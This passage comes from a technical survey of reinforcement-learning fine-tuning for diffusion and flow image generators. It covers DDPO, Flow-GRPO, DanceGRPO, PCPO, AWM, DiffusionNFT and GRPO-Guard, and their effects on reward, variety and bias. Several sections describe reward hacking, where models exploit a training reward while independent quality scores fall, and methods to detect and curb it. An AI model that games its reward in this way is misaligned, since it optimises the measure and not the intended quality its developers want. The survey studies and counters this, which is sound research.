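| Beauty | Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Small files | File size | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| Small files | Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| Large files | File size | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| Large files | Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

Training for beauty with DDPO removed more than half of the variety, while the fixed windows kept nearly all of it. But the fixed windows gained only 0.07 points of beauty, compared with DDPO's 0.44, and a model that has hardly changed will keep its variety anyway. The dynamic version is more convincing because it achieved about two-thirds of DDPO's gain and lost only 0.75 on the Vendi score, compared with DDPO's 5.79. However, it used a learning rate 30 times as high as the others on this task. A fairer test would stop DDPO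 at a beauty score of 5.41 and measure its variety there.

Barceló and colleagues say their rewards are on par with DDPO's or better. That is true of the dynamic version's rewards for file size, but not of the rewards for beauty. They also acknowledge a trade-off between reward and variety.

The results for small files fit their diagnosis poorly, because DDPO trained the early steps there too and variety rose from 10.34 to 13.04. They regard scores above the base model's as undesirable, since the extra variety may lie outside the original range of faces, and many of these images had turned dark. Still, training the early steps evidently does not reduce variety under every reward.

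These results all come from one face model. The Vendi score also depends heavily on the similarity function: the base model's faces score only 2.80 when compared by raw pixels. The score doesn't show which faces disappeared, either. A fall from 10.34 to 4.55 could mean fewer poses and backgrounds or fewer kinds of people, and only the second would add to the model's social bias.

### Giving the early steps more weight

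Eight months earlier, Yang, Chen and Zhou had recommended nearly the opposite in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (2024). They argued that the early steps should count for more in training because these steps set the outline, and people check whether a picture has the right shapes and matches the prompt before they look at the details.

They changed the DPO loss, which trains on pairs of images without a separate reward model. Let $k$ count the steps from the start of sampling, and let $d_k$ be the logarithm of a step's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. With plus and minus for the preferred and rejected trajectories, the loss over 50 steps is

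$$-\log\sigma\Big(C\sum_{k=0}^{49}\gamma^{k}\big(d_k^{+}-d_k^{-}\big)\Big)$$

where $C$ sets the strength of the pull towards the base model. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, all steps count equally, as in ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues used 0.9. The first ten steps then carry 65% of the total weight, up from 20%, and the first step counts about 175 times as much as the last.

The "dense reward" of the title is an assumption that every step has a hidden reward and that the quality of a trajectory is the discounted sum of these rewards. Training still gets only one judgement for each pair of finished images, and the discount fixes in advance how that judgement is divided among the steps. If a picture's only flaw is a hand smeared at step 45, most of the blame still goes to the first ten steps.

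The method worked well on the measures they used. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 trajectories, with HPS v2 choosing the preferred image in place of people:

| Model | HPS v2 score | Beauty score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.271 | 5.62 |
| Equal weights ($\gamma=1$) | 0.290 | 5.94 |
| Discounted ($\gamma=0.9$) | 0.301 | 6.31 |

HPS v2 provided both the training signal and the evaluation score, so the beauty score is more independent evidence. People also preferred the discounted model's images to the equally weighted model's in 65.1% of comparisons. In a model trained on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the estimate of the clean image showed a recognisable rabbit between the third and fifth steps, while the other models' estimates were still largely shapeless.

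Putting more weight on the early steps did not always help. With $\gamma=0.8$, training on the rabbit prompt progressed faster for the first fifth of the run, then became less stable and ended below the run with $\gamma=0.9$. On the large set of prompts, 0.95 finished slightly ahead of 0.9. Yang and colleagues suspect that a very small $\gamma$ overfits the first steps and neglects the later ones, which produce the details. They measured reward and human preference but not variety, so their experiments don't show whether the extra weight also sped up mode collapse.

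### Branches that share a beginning

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, put the trouble down to the terminal reward itself. They began by measuring how much the final steps can still change the result. Using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 steps, they stopped at some point, made three copies of the noisy image and finished each copy with different fresh noise. They did this 256 times for each stopping point and counted how often the three finished images included both a good and a poor match to the prompt:

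| Steps still to run when the copies part | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 20 (only the starting noise in common) | 66.4% |
| 14 | 43.0% |
| 10 | 28.9% |
| 6 | 15.6% |
| 2 | 8.2% |

The share of groups whose outcome is still undecided falls as more of the trajectory is fixed, as expected if the early steps matter most. At the halfway point, though, it is still nearly three in ten. Because a good start often ends in a bad image, the final score is a noisy measure of the early steps, which makes them hard to train.

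Some of that noise comes from the scorer. Hu and colleagues collected 768 pairs of images that shared 19 of their 20 denoising steps and looked identical. They scored each image with DDPO's prompt-matching reward, which relies on LLaVA's descriptions. In many pairs the two scores differed by more than 0.01, although a whole training run raised the average score by only 0.01 to 0.03. With a plain CLIP similarity score, almost all the differences were below 0.01, so Hu and colleagues recommend using that score as the reward.

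Their method, B²-DiffuRL, has two parts. One, backward progressive training, first trains only the last 14 denoising steps and gradually extends to all 20. The idea is that once the late steps work reliably, the final score will better reflect the quality of the early ones.

Branch sampling deals with the steps under training at any moment. The model runs once to the start of the training interval, say step $\tau$, and then finishes the image three times from there. If at least one result scores above the prompt's recent average and at least one below it, training uses the best and the worst. The score of each branch is

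$$r_i=V_\tau(x_\tau)+u_i$$

where $V_\tau(x_\tau)$ is the value of the shared noisy image, in the sense used earlier for credit assignment, and $u_i$ is the effect of everything after the split. In the difference between two branches, the shared part cancels:

$$r_{+}-r_{-}=u_{+}-u_{-}$$

If the prompt is again "a cup to the left of a book" and the cup is already on the right when the branches split, all three pictures have the same fault. The difference between them then reflects only how well the cup and the book were rendered in the late steps. DDPO would give those late steps a low score for a mistake that came from earlier steps.

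The cancellation is only partial in practice, because Hu and colleagues subtract the prompt's average from each score, not the branch's average. If the two images have scores of +1.5 and −0.5 after the subtraction, their common part of +0.5 still reinforces both, whatever the late steps did.

The comparison also doesn't show whether putting the cup on the right was a mistake. The early steps aren't trained until the training interval reaches them. By then the branches share only their starting noise, and one score again applies to all 20 steps. So the method isolates the late steps well but helps the early ones mostly indirectly, by making the late steps more reliable.

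### How much variety the branches saved

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of prompt: animals doing things, fruit and vegetables in given colours, and pairs of objects in a given position. They asked 80 people to compare images from the base model, DDPO and B²-DiffuRL and choose the one that best fitted the prompt. B²-DiffuRL came first for all three kinds. On animal prompts that were not in the training list, the CLIP score rose from 0.352 to 0.370 with DDPO and to 0.375 with B²-DiffuRL.

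For variety they used the Inception Score, with CLIP's image encoder in place of the usual classifier:

| Prompts | Base model | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and activities | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| Coloured fruit and vegetables | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Objects in position | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

These differences are small. On the animal prompts, DDPO lost 0.029, about 2% of the base score, and B²-DiffuRL lost 0.005. B²-DiffuRL therefore avoided about four-fifths of DDPO's loss on animals, but only about a third on the coloured fruit and vegetables and a quarter on the objects. Hu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, but the table does not show how much the results varied between seeds. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, because the order is the same in every row and adding the two techniques to three other training algorithms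 also raised the score each time.

The difference looks larger in the pictures than in the scores. DDPO turned the animals into cartoons, as it had in the original experiments, and often reduced the background to a single colour. B²-DiffuRL mostly kept the base model's mix of styles. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the branches. If a cartoon bear washing dishes tends to score higher than a photographic one, a model trained the ordinary way learns to draw cartoons. Images from one branch usually share a style, so style can't explain why one scored higher.

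In tests, backward training alone improved the match to the prompt, and adding branches improved it further and also preserved variety. Backward training already delays the training of the early steps, so if training those steps less were enough to prevent collapse, the branches should have added little.

### Different images at the same score

Another approach kept all the steps in training from the start. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the Pinterest group) attributed reward hacking partly to scoring only the finished image. Its method, TDPO-R, trains a small network called a critic to predict the final score from each noisy image. Each step's score is then the actual final score minus the critic's prediction.

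This difference, which Zhang and colleagues call a temporal reward, is essentially the learned baseline that Fan and colleagues had tried in DPOK, and such a baseline helps the early steps least.

TDPO-R also updates the model after each denoising step, which makes 100 updates per round where the usual version of DDPO made two. Every ten rounds, it resets the critic's active neurons (those that respond to the images), and the "R" stands for this reset. Resetting the active neurons reduced reward hacking, while resetting the inactive ones made it worse. Zhang and colleagues had expected the inactive neurons to be the problem, as earlier work on reinforcement learning suggested. Their tentative explanation is that the active neurons overfit to the first rounds of training and the inactive ones limit overfitting.

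Their way of measuring reward hacking is also useful for other methods. They trained on one reward, such as the beauty score, and tracked a second, such as ImageReward. If the second score stalls or falls as the first rises, the model is probably exploiting the first. In three such pairings, TDPO-R scored higher on the second reward than DDPO and AlignProp did at the same training score. For the beauty score, the resets worked better than a KL penalty.

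They also compared pictures from models that had all reached a beauty score of about 7. AlignProp produced only paintings, all in one style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds. They chose these examples for display and did not compute a variety score, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, how much variety a model loses depends on how it was trained as well as on the score it reaches.

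A side experiment also suggests this. When DDPO also made 100 updates per round, with the reward, steps and division of credit unchanged, it learned faster but did worse on the second reward at the same training score.

### Early steps or the reward itself

A simple argument puts the blame for mode collapse on the objective. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that an average can never be higher than the maximum:

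$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big]\le\max_{x} r(x,c)$$

The two sides are equal only if the model puts all its probability on the top-scoring images. If one image has the highest score for a prompt, a model trained only to maximise the average reward will end up producing only that image, even if the reward is flawless. Clark and colleagues had treated reward hacking as a sign of deficient reward models, but Jena and colleagues reply that a better reward model would not prevent this collapse.

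The proof assumes that training runs to the end and that the model can represent any distribution. Real runs stop long before that, so it gives the direction of travel but not the speed. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the speed with an idealised equation. Suppose a prompt has several kinds of image, where kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the model's output and has an average reward $\bar r_k$. Then

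$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\big(\bar r_k-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over all kinds. Any kind that scores above average grows at the expense of the rest, and the gap keeps compounding. Take the earlier example in which 70% of a model's chief executives are men, and suppose that pictures of men score just 0.1 higher on average. By $t=20$ the share of men is about 95%. If the two averages were equal, the share would stay at 70%.

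So even a slight preference for the majority in a reward model is enough to make an inherited bias much worse. This could be why training on ImageReward alone increased the skew in skin tone in the Pinterest study.

The equation also fits Barceló and colleagues' results for small files, where the reward favoured images that the base model seldom made and variety rose, at least for a while. None of this depends on which denoising steps the training covers.

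The early steps matter because different kinds of image separate there. Liu and colleagues generated sets of images that shared their first steps and then diverged. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. They add that the usual KL penalty is weakest during these steps.

Jena and colleagues provide the most direct test, which reverses the switching experiment of Barceló and colleagues. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT, then started sampling with the base model and gradually switched to the tuned one. This method, which they call Annealed Importance Guidance, needs no further training. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn", the tuned model alone had repeated nearly the same pose and background. Combining the two models restored much of the base model's variety and kept the images attractive. It also balanced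 reward and variety better than a KL penalty or shrinking the LoRA weights, and people in a user study found the images more varied and better than those from the tuned model alone.

DRaFT's gradient covers only the last steps, so this model lost variety in the early steps without being trained on them directly. The changes reached those steps through the shared weights, which must also happen in Barceló and colleagues' windowed training, since it never freezes the early steps. Direct over-training of the early steps is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of collapse. It seems more likely that the reward drives the loss of variety and that most of the loss takes effect in the early steps. The speed of the loss would then depend on details such as the update schedule and how training assigns credit.

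Reward can also increase without collapse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that a method that rewards variety directly achieves better combinations of reward and variety, and concludes that the two goals are compatible.

Leaving the early steps to the base model is a problem for fairness because it preserves the model's skew along with its variety. If perceived gender is settled early, as in Li and Chen's portraits, the balance of men and women will stay close to what the base model learned from the web. Correcting that balance requires changing the early steps, which these methods are designed to preserve.

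## 2025: group comparison and the move to flow models

By 2025, many of the strongest image generators were flow models. DDPO could not train them directly, because it adjusts the probabilities of random steps and a flow model's steps are normally not random. In May 2025, two groups solved this problem in nearly the same way. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on text-to-image flow models, while *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also covered diffusion models and video. Both papers also used a simpler baseline from language-model training, comparing each image with others made from the same prompt.

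### Steps without a probability

With noise at $t=1$ and the image at $t=0$, the usual sampler of a flow model repeats

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,\Delta t$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. A given noisy image and prompt have only one possible result. Once training changes the weights even slightly, the model would take a slightly different step, and the step it took before becomes impossible. The ratio $\rho_t$, which DDPO needs for every stored step, is then zero. The formula for the gradient fails too, because it divides by the noise level. A deterministic sampler does assign a probability density to its output, but Liu and colleagues rule out using it, because computing it means working out how the flow stretches or squeezes the space around each noisy image, which is expensive.

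The second problem is that the sampler is deterministic. Two images from one prompt can differ only through their starting noise, so training can't compare two continuations of the same noisy image.

### Noise that leaves the distribution unchanged

Flow-GRPO replaces this sampler with a random one that gives the same distribution of noisy images at every $t$. The noisy images that the model might produce at a given $t$ can be thought of as a cloud of points, densest where images are most likely. The velocity moves this cloud from noise to pictures. Adding fresh noise would also spread the cloud out, so the new sampler adds a pull towards the dense regions that exactly cancels the spreading.

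The size of the pull follows from a standard equation. Noise of strength $\sigma_t$ changes the density $p_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t=\nabla\cdot\Big(p_t\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t\Big)$$

and an extra drift $b$ changes it at the rate $-\nabla\cdot(p_t\,b)$. The two cancel if $b=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$. This needs no second network, because for a rectified flow

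$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v_t(x_t)}{t}$$

and the numerator, $x_t+(1-t)v_t$, is simply the model's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. The new update rule is

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon$$

Each step removes a little more of the estimated noise than usual, then adds some fresh noise. This makes the step Gaussian, so it has a probability that training can raise or lower.

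Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a=0.7$, which gives 2.1 at $t=0.9$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$, so most of the exploration happens in the early steps. The model learned slowly with $a=0.1$, and raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1 did not improve learning further. Even more noise degraded the images so much that every reward was zero and training failed. DanceGRPO uses the same conversion with a constant $\sigma_t$, and values above 0.3 sometimes left visible noise in the tuned model's images.

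The random and ordinary samplers match exactly only with a perfect network and infinitely short steps. With 40 steps, images from the random sampler looked the same as ordinary ones, but with 10, colours drifted and fine detail blurred. Flow-GRPO trains on 10-step images and returns to the ordinary 40-step sampler afterwards. Training only requires comparing images within a group, and rough images are evidently good enough for that. Using 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

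### Judging each image against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) began as a method for language models. For each prompt, the model makes a group of $G$ images, and the advantage of image $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the last two images more likely and those that produced the first two less likely, and the best and worst images count three times as much as the middle ones. These advantages go into the same clipped objective that DDPO uses.

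DDPO's running average of rewards for each prompt requires the prompt to recur during training. Group comparison instead averages the rewards within a group of images generated from the same prompt, so a prompt can be used just once. It also removes the need for a separate network to predict the reward, but it requires many images per prompt, 24 in Flow-GRPO.

As with DDPO's normalisation, tiny differences can count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 would give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward still scores each image separately, so it can't measure a skew across the group.

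Credit assignment is as crude as before. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that an image's advantage has the same value at every step. Two design choices make the resulting training signal less noisy. One is using fewer steps. If all steps matter equally, each accounts for 10% of the variance in the advantage that weights it when there are 10 steps, and 2% when there are 50. The other is DanceGRPO's use of the same starting noise for every image in a group. The group's mean reward then estimates the value of that starting noise, and subtracting the mean removes the starting noise's effect from the advantage. Xue and colleagues adopted shared noise because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video.

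### What the two methods achieved

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, on three rewards. The first came from GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the objects in a picture and their number, colour and position. The model's score rose from 63% to 95%, above OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 84%. The second reward counted the wrong letters in a requested sign, and accuracy on this task rose from 59% to 92%. The third was PickScore.

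The largest GenEval gain was in position, which rose from 24% to 99%. Layout settles in the early denoising steps, so gradient methods that train only the last steps, such as DRaFT, can improve it only indirectly. Assigning equal credit to each of ten denoising steps was evidently enough to teach a model where to place objects, at least with a reward that checks position directly.

Some of the gain could be specific to the detector, since the same detector provided both the reward and the test. Results on other material suggest that most of the gain is real. Accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on object types absent from training. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 13% to 48%. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for spatial arrangement nearly doubled, while the score for texture fell slightly.

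Much depended on the KL penalty. The table shows the score on each task, followed by three measures of general quality on unrelated prompts:

| Reward | KL penalty | Task score | Beauty | Freedom from distortion | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
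| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score but its pictures deteriorated. When it was trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality measures held up but variety collapsed, as different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. The evidence for this is sample images rather than a variety score. The penalty prevented both problems but made training longer. Liu and colleagues add that stopping early is no substitute for the penalty, because the penalised model eventually reaches the same high reward without losing quality.

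In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong applied one algorithm to both diffusion and flow models, for text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation. They trained four base models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX, HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V) with five kinds of reward, one of them a simple pass or fail. Each run used more than 10,000 prompts. They present this scale as a breakthrough, saying that earlier policy-gradient methods became unstable beyond about 100 prompts, but the Pinterest group had already trained a DDPO-style method on over a million.

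DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on HPS v2.1, an updated version of HPS v2, from 0.239 to 0.365. That was well above DDPO's 0.297 but only slightly above ReFL's 0.357. In video, DanceGRPO raised a score for motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85.

Training FLUX on HPS v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and models trained this way tended to produce pictures with an unnatural, oily look. Adding a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, raised GenEval to 0.687 but lost about half of the HPS gain. Xue and colleagues combined the rewards by computing a separate advantage for each and adding them, so that a reward with a wide range of scores would not dominate the other. They left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests. This finding conflicts with Flow-GRPO's results, and the drop in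 FLUX's GenEval score suggests that some protection was necessary.

They also compared training on different parts of the trajectory. The first 30% of the steps contributed far more than their share, but training on those alone worked less well than training on all the steps. Choosing which steps to train soon became its own research topic, with methods such as MixGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO.

### How the sampler weights the steps

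For the same advantage and the same $\varepsilon$, steps with less noise get a larger push. As in DDPO's gradient, the push on a step's centre $\mu$ is $\varepsilon/s_t$, where $s_t=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ is the step's noise level. A step with a noise level of 0.05 therefore gets ten times the push of a step with a noise level of 0.5.

The network predicts a velocity, and the sampler turns this into a centre. Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, combined the two effects into one weight per step:

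$$w(t)=\frac{\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\Big(1+\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big)$$

With Flow-GRPO's choice of $\sigma_t$, the weight $w(t)$ simplifies to a constant times $\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$. For steps of equal length, the weight at $t=0.1$ is nine times the weight at $t=0.9$, so the late steps dominate. The KL penalty for a given change in velocity grows with the square of $w(t)$, which makes it 81 times as strong at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The penalty therefore restrains the early steps least, and most of the loss of variety takes effect in those steps. DanceGRPO's constant noise makes $w(t)$ roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Because FLUX's schedule has short early steps, this gives them more weight relative to their length. A step a quarter as long as another gets half as much weight, which is twice what it would get in proportion to its length.

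Lee and Ye call this "disproportionate credit assignment" and regard it as an accident of the sampler's mathematics. The label is only partly right. A standard identity for Gaussian noise says that

$$\frac{1}{s_t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\mu+s_t\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla V(\mu+s_t\varepsilon)\big]$$

where $V$ is the value of the next noisy image. The left side is the average push from the policy gradient, and on the right the factor $1/s_t$ has gone. A quiet step gets a bigger push for each unit of $\varepsilon$, but its noise changes the picture less, and on average the two effects cancel. The factor does not cancel for the luck of all the other steps, which the shared score also contains. So the sampler's weights make the gradients of quiet steps noisy, without making them wrong on average. They also push those steps past the clipping limit more often, and that does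 introduce bias.

PCPO (Proportionate Credit Policy Optimization) weights each step in proportion to its length. For diffusion models, Lee and Ye choose the noise level at each step so that the weight is constant, and sample with those levels. The policy gradient is still exact, but for a slightly different sampler. A flow model's sampler would need drastic changes, so they keep it as it is and rescale each step's term in the training objective. This changes the average gradient, in effect accepting some bias in exchange for a less noisy gradient.

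PCPO's second, smaller fix is for a rounding error. The ratio $\rho_t$ should be exactly 1 before the first update of a round, but its average was 0.99997 to 0.99998. With a clipping limit of 0.0001, that error uses up a fifth to a third of the permitted range. PCPO avoids the step that causes the error by working with $\log\rho_t$ directly.

The table shows how many rounds of training each method needed to reach a given reward:

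| Baseline and model | Reward | Target | Baseline | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Beauty | 6.90 | 147 | 118 |
| DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Match to the prompt | 0.52 | 191 | 146 |
| DanceGRPO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS v2.1 | 0.37 | 236 | 188 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX | HPS v2.1 | 0.36 | 209 | 148 |

These are savings of 20 to 29%, which Lee and Ye express as speed-ups of 25 to 41%. The full results vary more. With half as many images per round, PCPO reached a beauty score of 6.30 in 70 rounds, while DDPO needed 165. On the prompt-matching reward with small rounds, PCPO reached the two lowest targets more slowly than DDPO and the two highest more quickly.

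Image quality also degraded less with PCPO. After training FLUX, the Fréchet distance from the base model's images was 40.4 with PCPO and 46.2 with DanceGRPO, even though PCPO had the higher reward. People preferred PCPO's images after 120 rounds to DanceGRPO's after 180 or 240. The evidence that PCPO preserves variety is weaker. A direct measure of how much images of the same prompt differ showed no significant effect of PCPO by itself. Lee and Ye treat a lower Inception Score as a sign of less collapse, because larger rounds, which should preserve variety, also lowered it. But Hu and colleagues had treated a higher score as a sign of more variety, so the score is weak evidence either way.

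An experiment by Lee and Ye on FLUX bears on the dispute over the early steps. They gave DanceGRPO's early steps even more weight, and the model improved slightly faster at first but ended up behind the unmodified version. Extra weight on the early steps alone therefore does not reliably improve results. It may help with Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, which gives those steps too little weight, and do harm with DanceGRPO's, which already favours them.

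### Training on finished images instead of trajectories

In September 2025, *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduced methods that train on finished images and discard the intermediate denoising steps. The model generates images with any sampler, and the images are scored. Both methods then add noise to each finished image again, as in the original imitation training, and have the model predict the velocity. This training moves the model towards good images and away from bad ones.

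Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) is the simpler of the two. It multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by the group advantage:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat A\;\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\Big],\qquad x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\varepsilon$$

This form applies to images from the current model and omits any KL penalty. Training makes the model better at restoring an image from noise if the advantage is positive, and worse if it is negative. AWM repeats this at six noise levels for each image.

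DiffusionNFT reaches a similar update by another route. It converts the group-relative score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that the image counts as good. With $v_{\text{old}}$ for the model that made the images and $v=\varepsilon-x_0$, the loss is

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta^{+}-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^{-}-v\rVert^2$$

$$v_\theta^{+}=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^{-}=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta$$

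If $\beta=1$, then $v_\theta^{+}$ is the model under training and $v_\theta^{-}$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old model. Training the mirror image to reproduce a bad picture moves the real model the opposite way. For a single image, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+(2r-1)(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

An image with $r=1$ pulls the model toward it at full strength, one with $r=0$ pushes the model away equally strongly, and one with $r=0.5$ has no effect. The factor $2r-1$ is the image's score minus the group's mean, divided by a scale and limited to between −1 and 1. For the four images scored 0.2 to 0.8, with the standard deviation of their scores as the scale, the factor would be −1, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.

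Both methods again treat the whole image as one decision, as reward-weighted training did in 2023. Black and colleagues concluded that DDPO beat that approach because it used exact step probabilities. The newer results suggest another reason: reward-weighted training never pushed the model away from bad images. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad images from DiffusionNFT, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

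AWM also comes with an argument that exact step probabilities are a handicap. Xue and colleagues prove that raising the likelihood of DDPO's steps amounts, apart from errors due to finite step length, to ordinary denoising training with a noisy target. At each step, the model learns to predict the slightly cleaner image $x_s$ where imitation training would use the finished image $x_0$. Both targets lead to the same ideal model, but $x_s$ contains the sampler's fresh noise. The extra variance in each dimension is

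$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}$$

which is zero for a clean target, $s=0$. At $t=0.5$, a step to $s=0.4$ gives 3.2 and a step half as long gives 8.1, so finer steps make the target noisier. In a check on two small image collections, ordinary training with noisy targets also produced worse images for the same amount of training.

### Speed, and what becomes of credit

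Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO on four single rewards. On GenEval it reached 98% in about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. In a separate run, one model trained on five rewards scored 94% on GenEval and 91% on text. The Flow-GRPO models specialised for GenEval and text scored 95% and 92% on their own tasks, but each scored only 66% on the other's.

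AWM reached Flow-GRPO's GenEval score about 16 times as fast. Its other comparisons, in hours of graphics-processor time, were:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.92 in 22 hours |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours |
| FLUX, text | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours |

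The change of loss accounts for only part of the speedup. Both methods also skip guidance, which normally requires running the network twice at every step, and they can use more efficient samplers. The comparisons measure reward against training time, so they don't show whether the faster methods reduce variety more. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity.

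Training does not use a sampling trajectory, so there are no steps to divide the credit among. Training on clean targets also removes the noise that comes from the sampler. But each image still gets a single score that doesn't separate layout from details. The resulting advantage applies at every noise level, so a flaw in the details counts against the layout too, as in Diffusion-DPO.

AWM and DiffusionNFT also have to set how much each noise level counts, which raises the old question of early versus late steps again. A weight of $(1-t)/t$ would make AWM's loss a proper bound on the image's likelihood, but it heavily favours the late, nearly finished stage. Xue and colleagues found that equal weights or a weight of $t$ worked better. In DiffusionNFT, a weight of $1-t$ made training collapse, and Zheng and colleagues chose a weight that amounts to $t$ divided by the size of the model's current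 error. Both groups, using different losses, found that noisy images, which correspond to early steps, should count at least as much as nearly clean ones.

### Keeping the reward from running away

Liu and colleagues reported very little reward hacking with Flow-GRPO. Five months later, *GRPO-Guard*, which shares several authors with that paper, showed runs in which the training reward kept rising while an independent quality score steadily fell. The images lost detail and variety and matched their prompts less well. This happens partly because the ratios shift downward, as described earlier, which weakens clipping for high-scoring images.

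The remedy is to correct the ratio before clipping it. If an update has moved the centre of a step by $d$, the corrected value is

$$\log\hat\rho_t=s_t\Big(\log\rho_t+\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}\Big)=\varepsilon^{\top}d$$

Adding the second term in the brackets removes the downward shift, and multiplying by $s_t$ removes the dependence on the noise level, so one clipping limit can work for all the steps. For Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, a given change in velocity now affects each step in proportion to its length, the same weighting that Lee and Ye derived in a different way. A further adjustment evens out the gradients across noise levels so no single stage of sampling dominates.

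In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX, the independent score stayed stable at training rewards where Flow-GRPO's had dropped. Comparing the two at the same training reward is fair, because a method that has learned less will look safer. The correction also avoids the slowdown of a heavy KL penalty, but it doesn't change which images the reward model scores highly. If a reward model gives higher scores to oily or lighter skin, careful clipping will only make the image model move in that direction more steadily.

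### Use in released models

Companies that build image and video generators did much of this work. ByteDance staff led DanceGRPO, and Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, took part in Flow-GRPO and *GRPO-Guard*. NVIDIA and Adobe researchers worked on DiffusionNFT and AWM. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), research based on Flow-GRPO has grown rapidly since mid-2025 and now covers video, speech and 3D objects.

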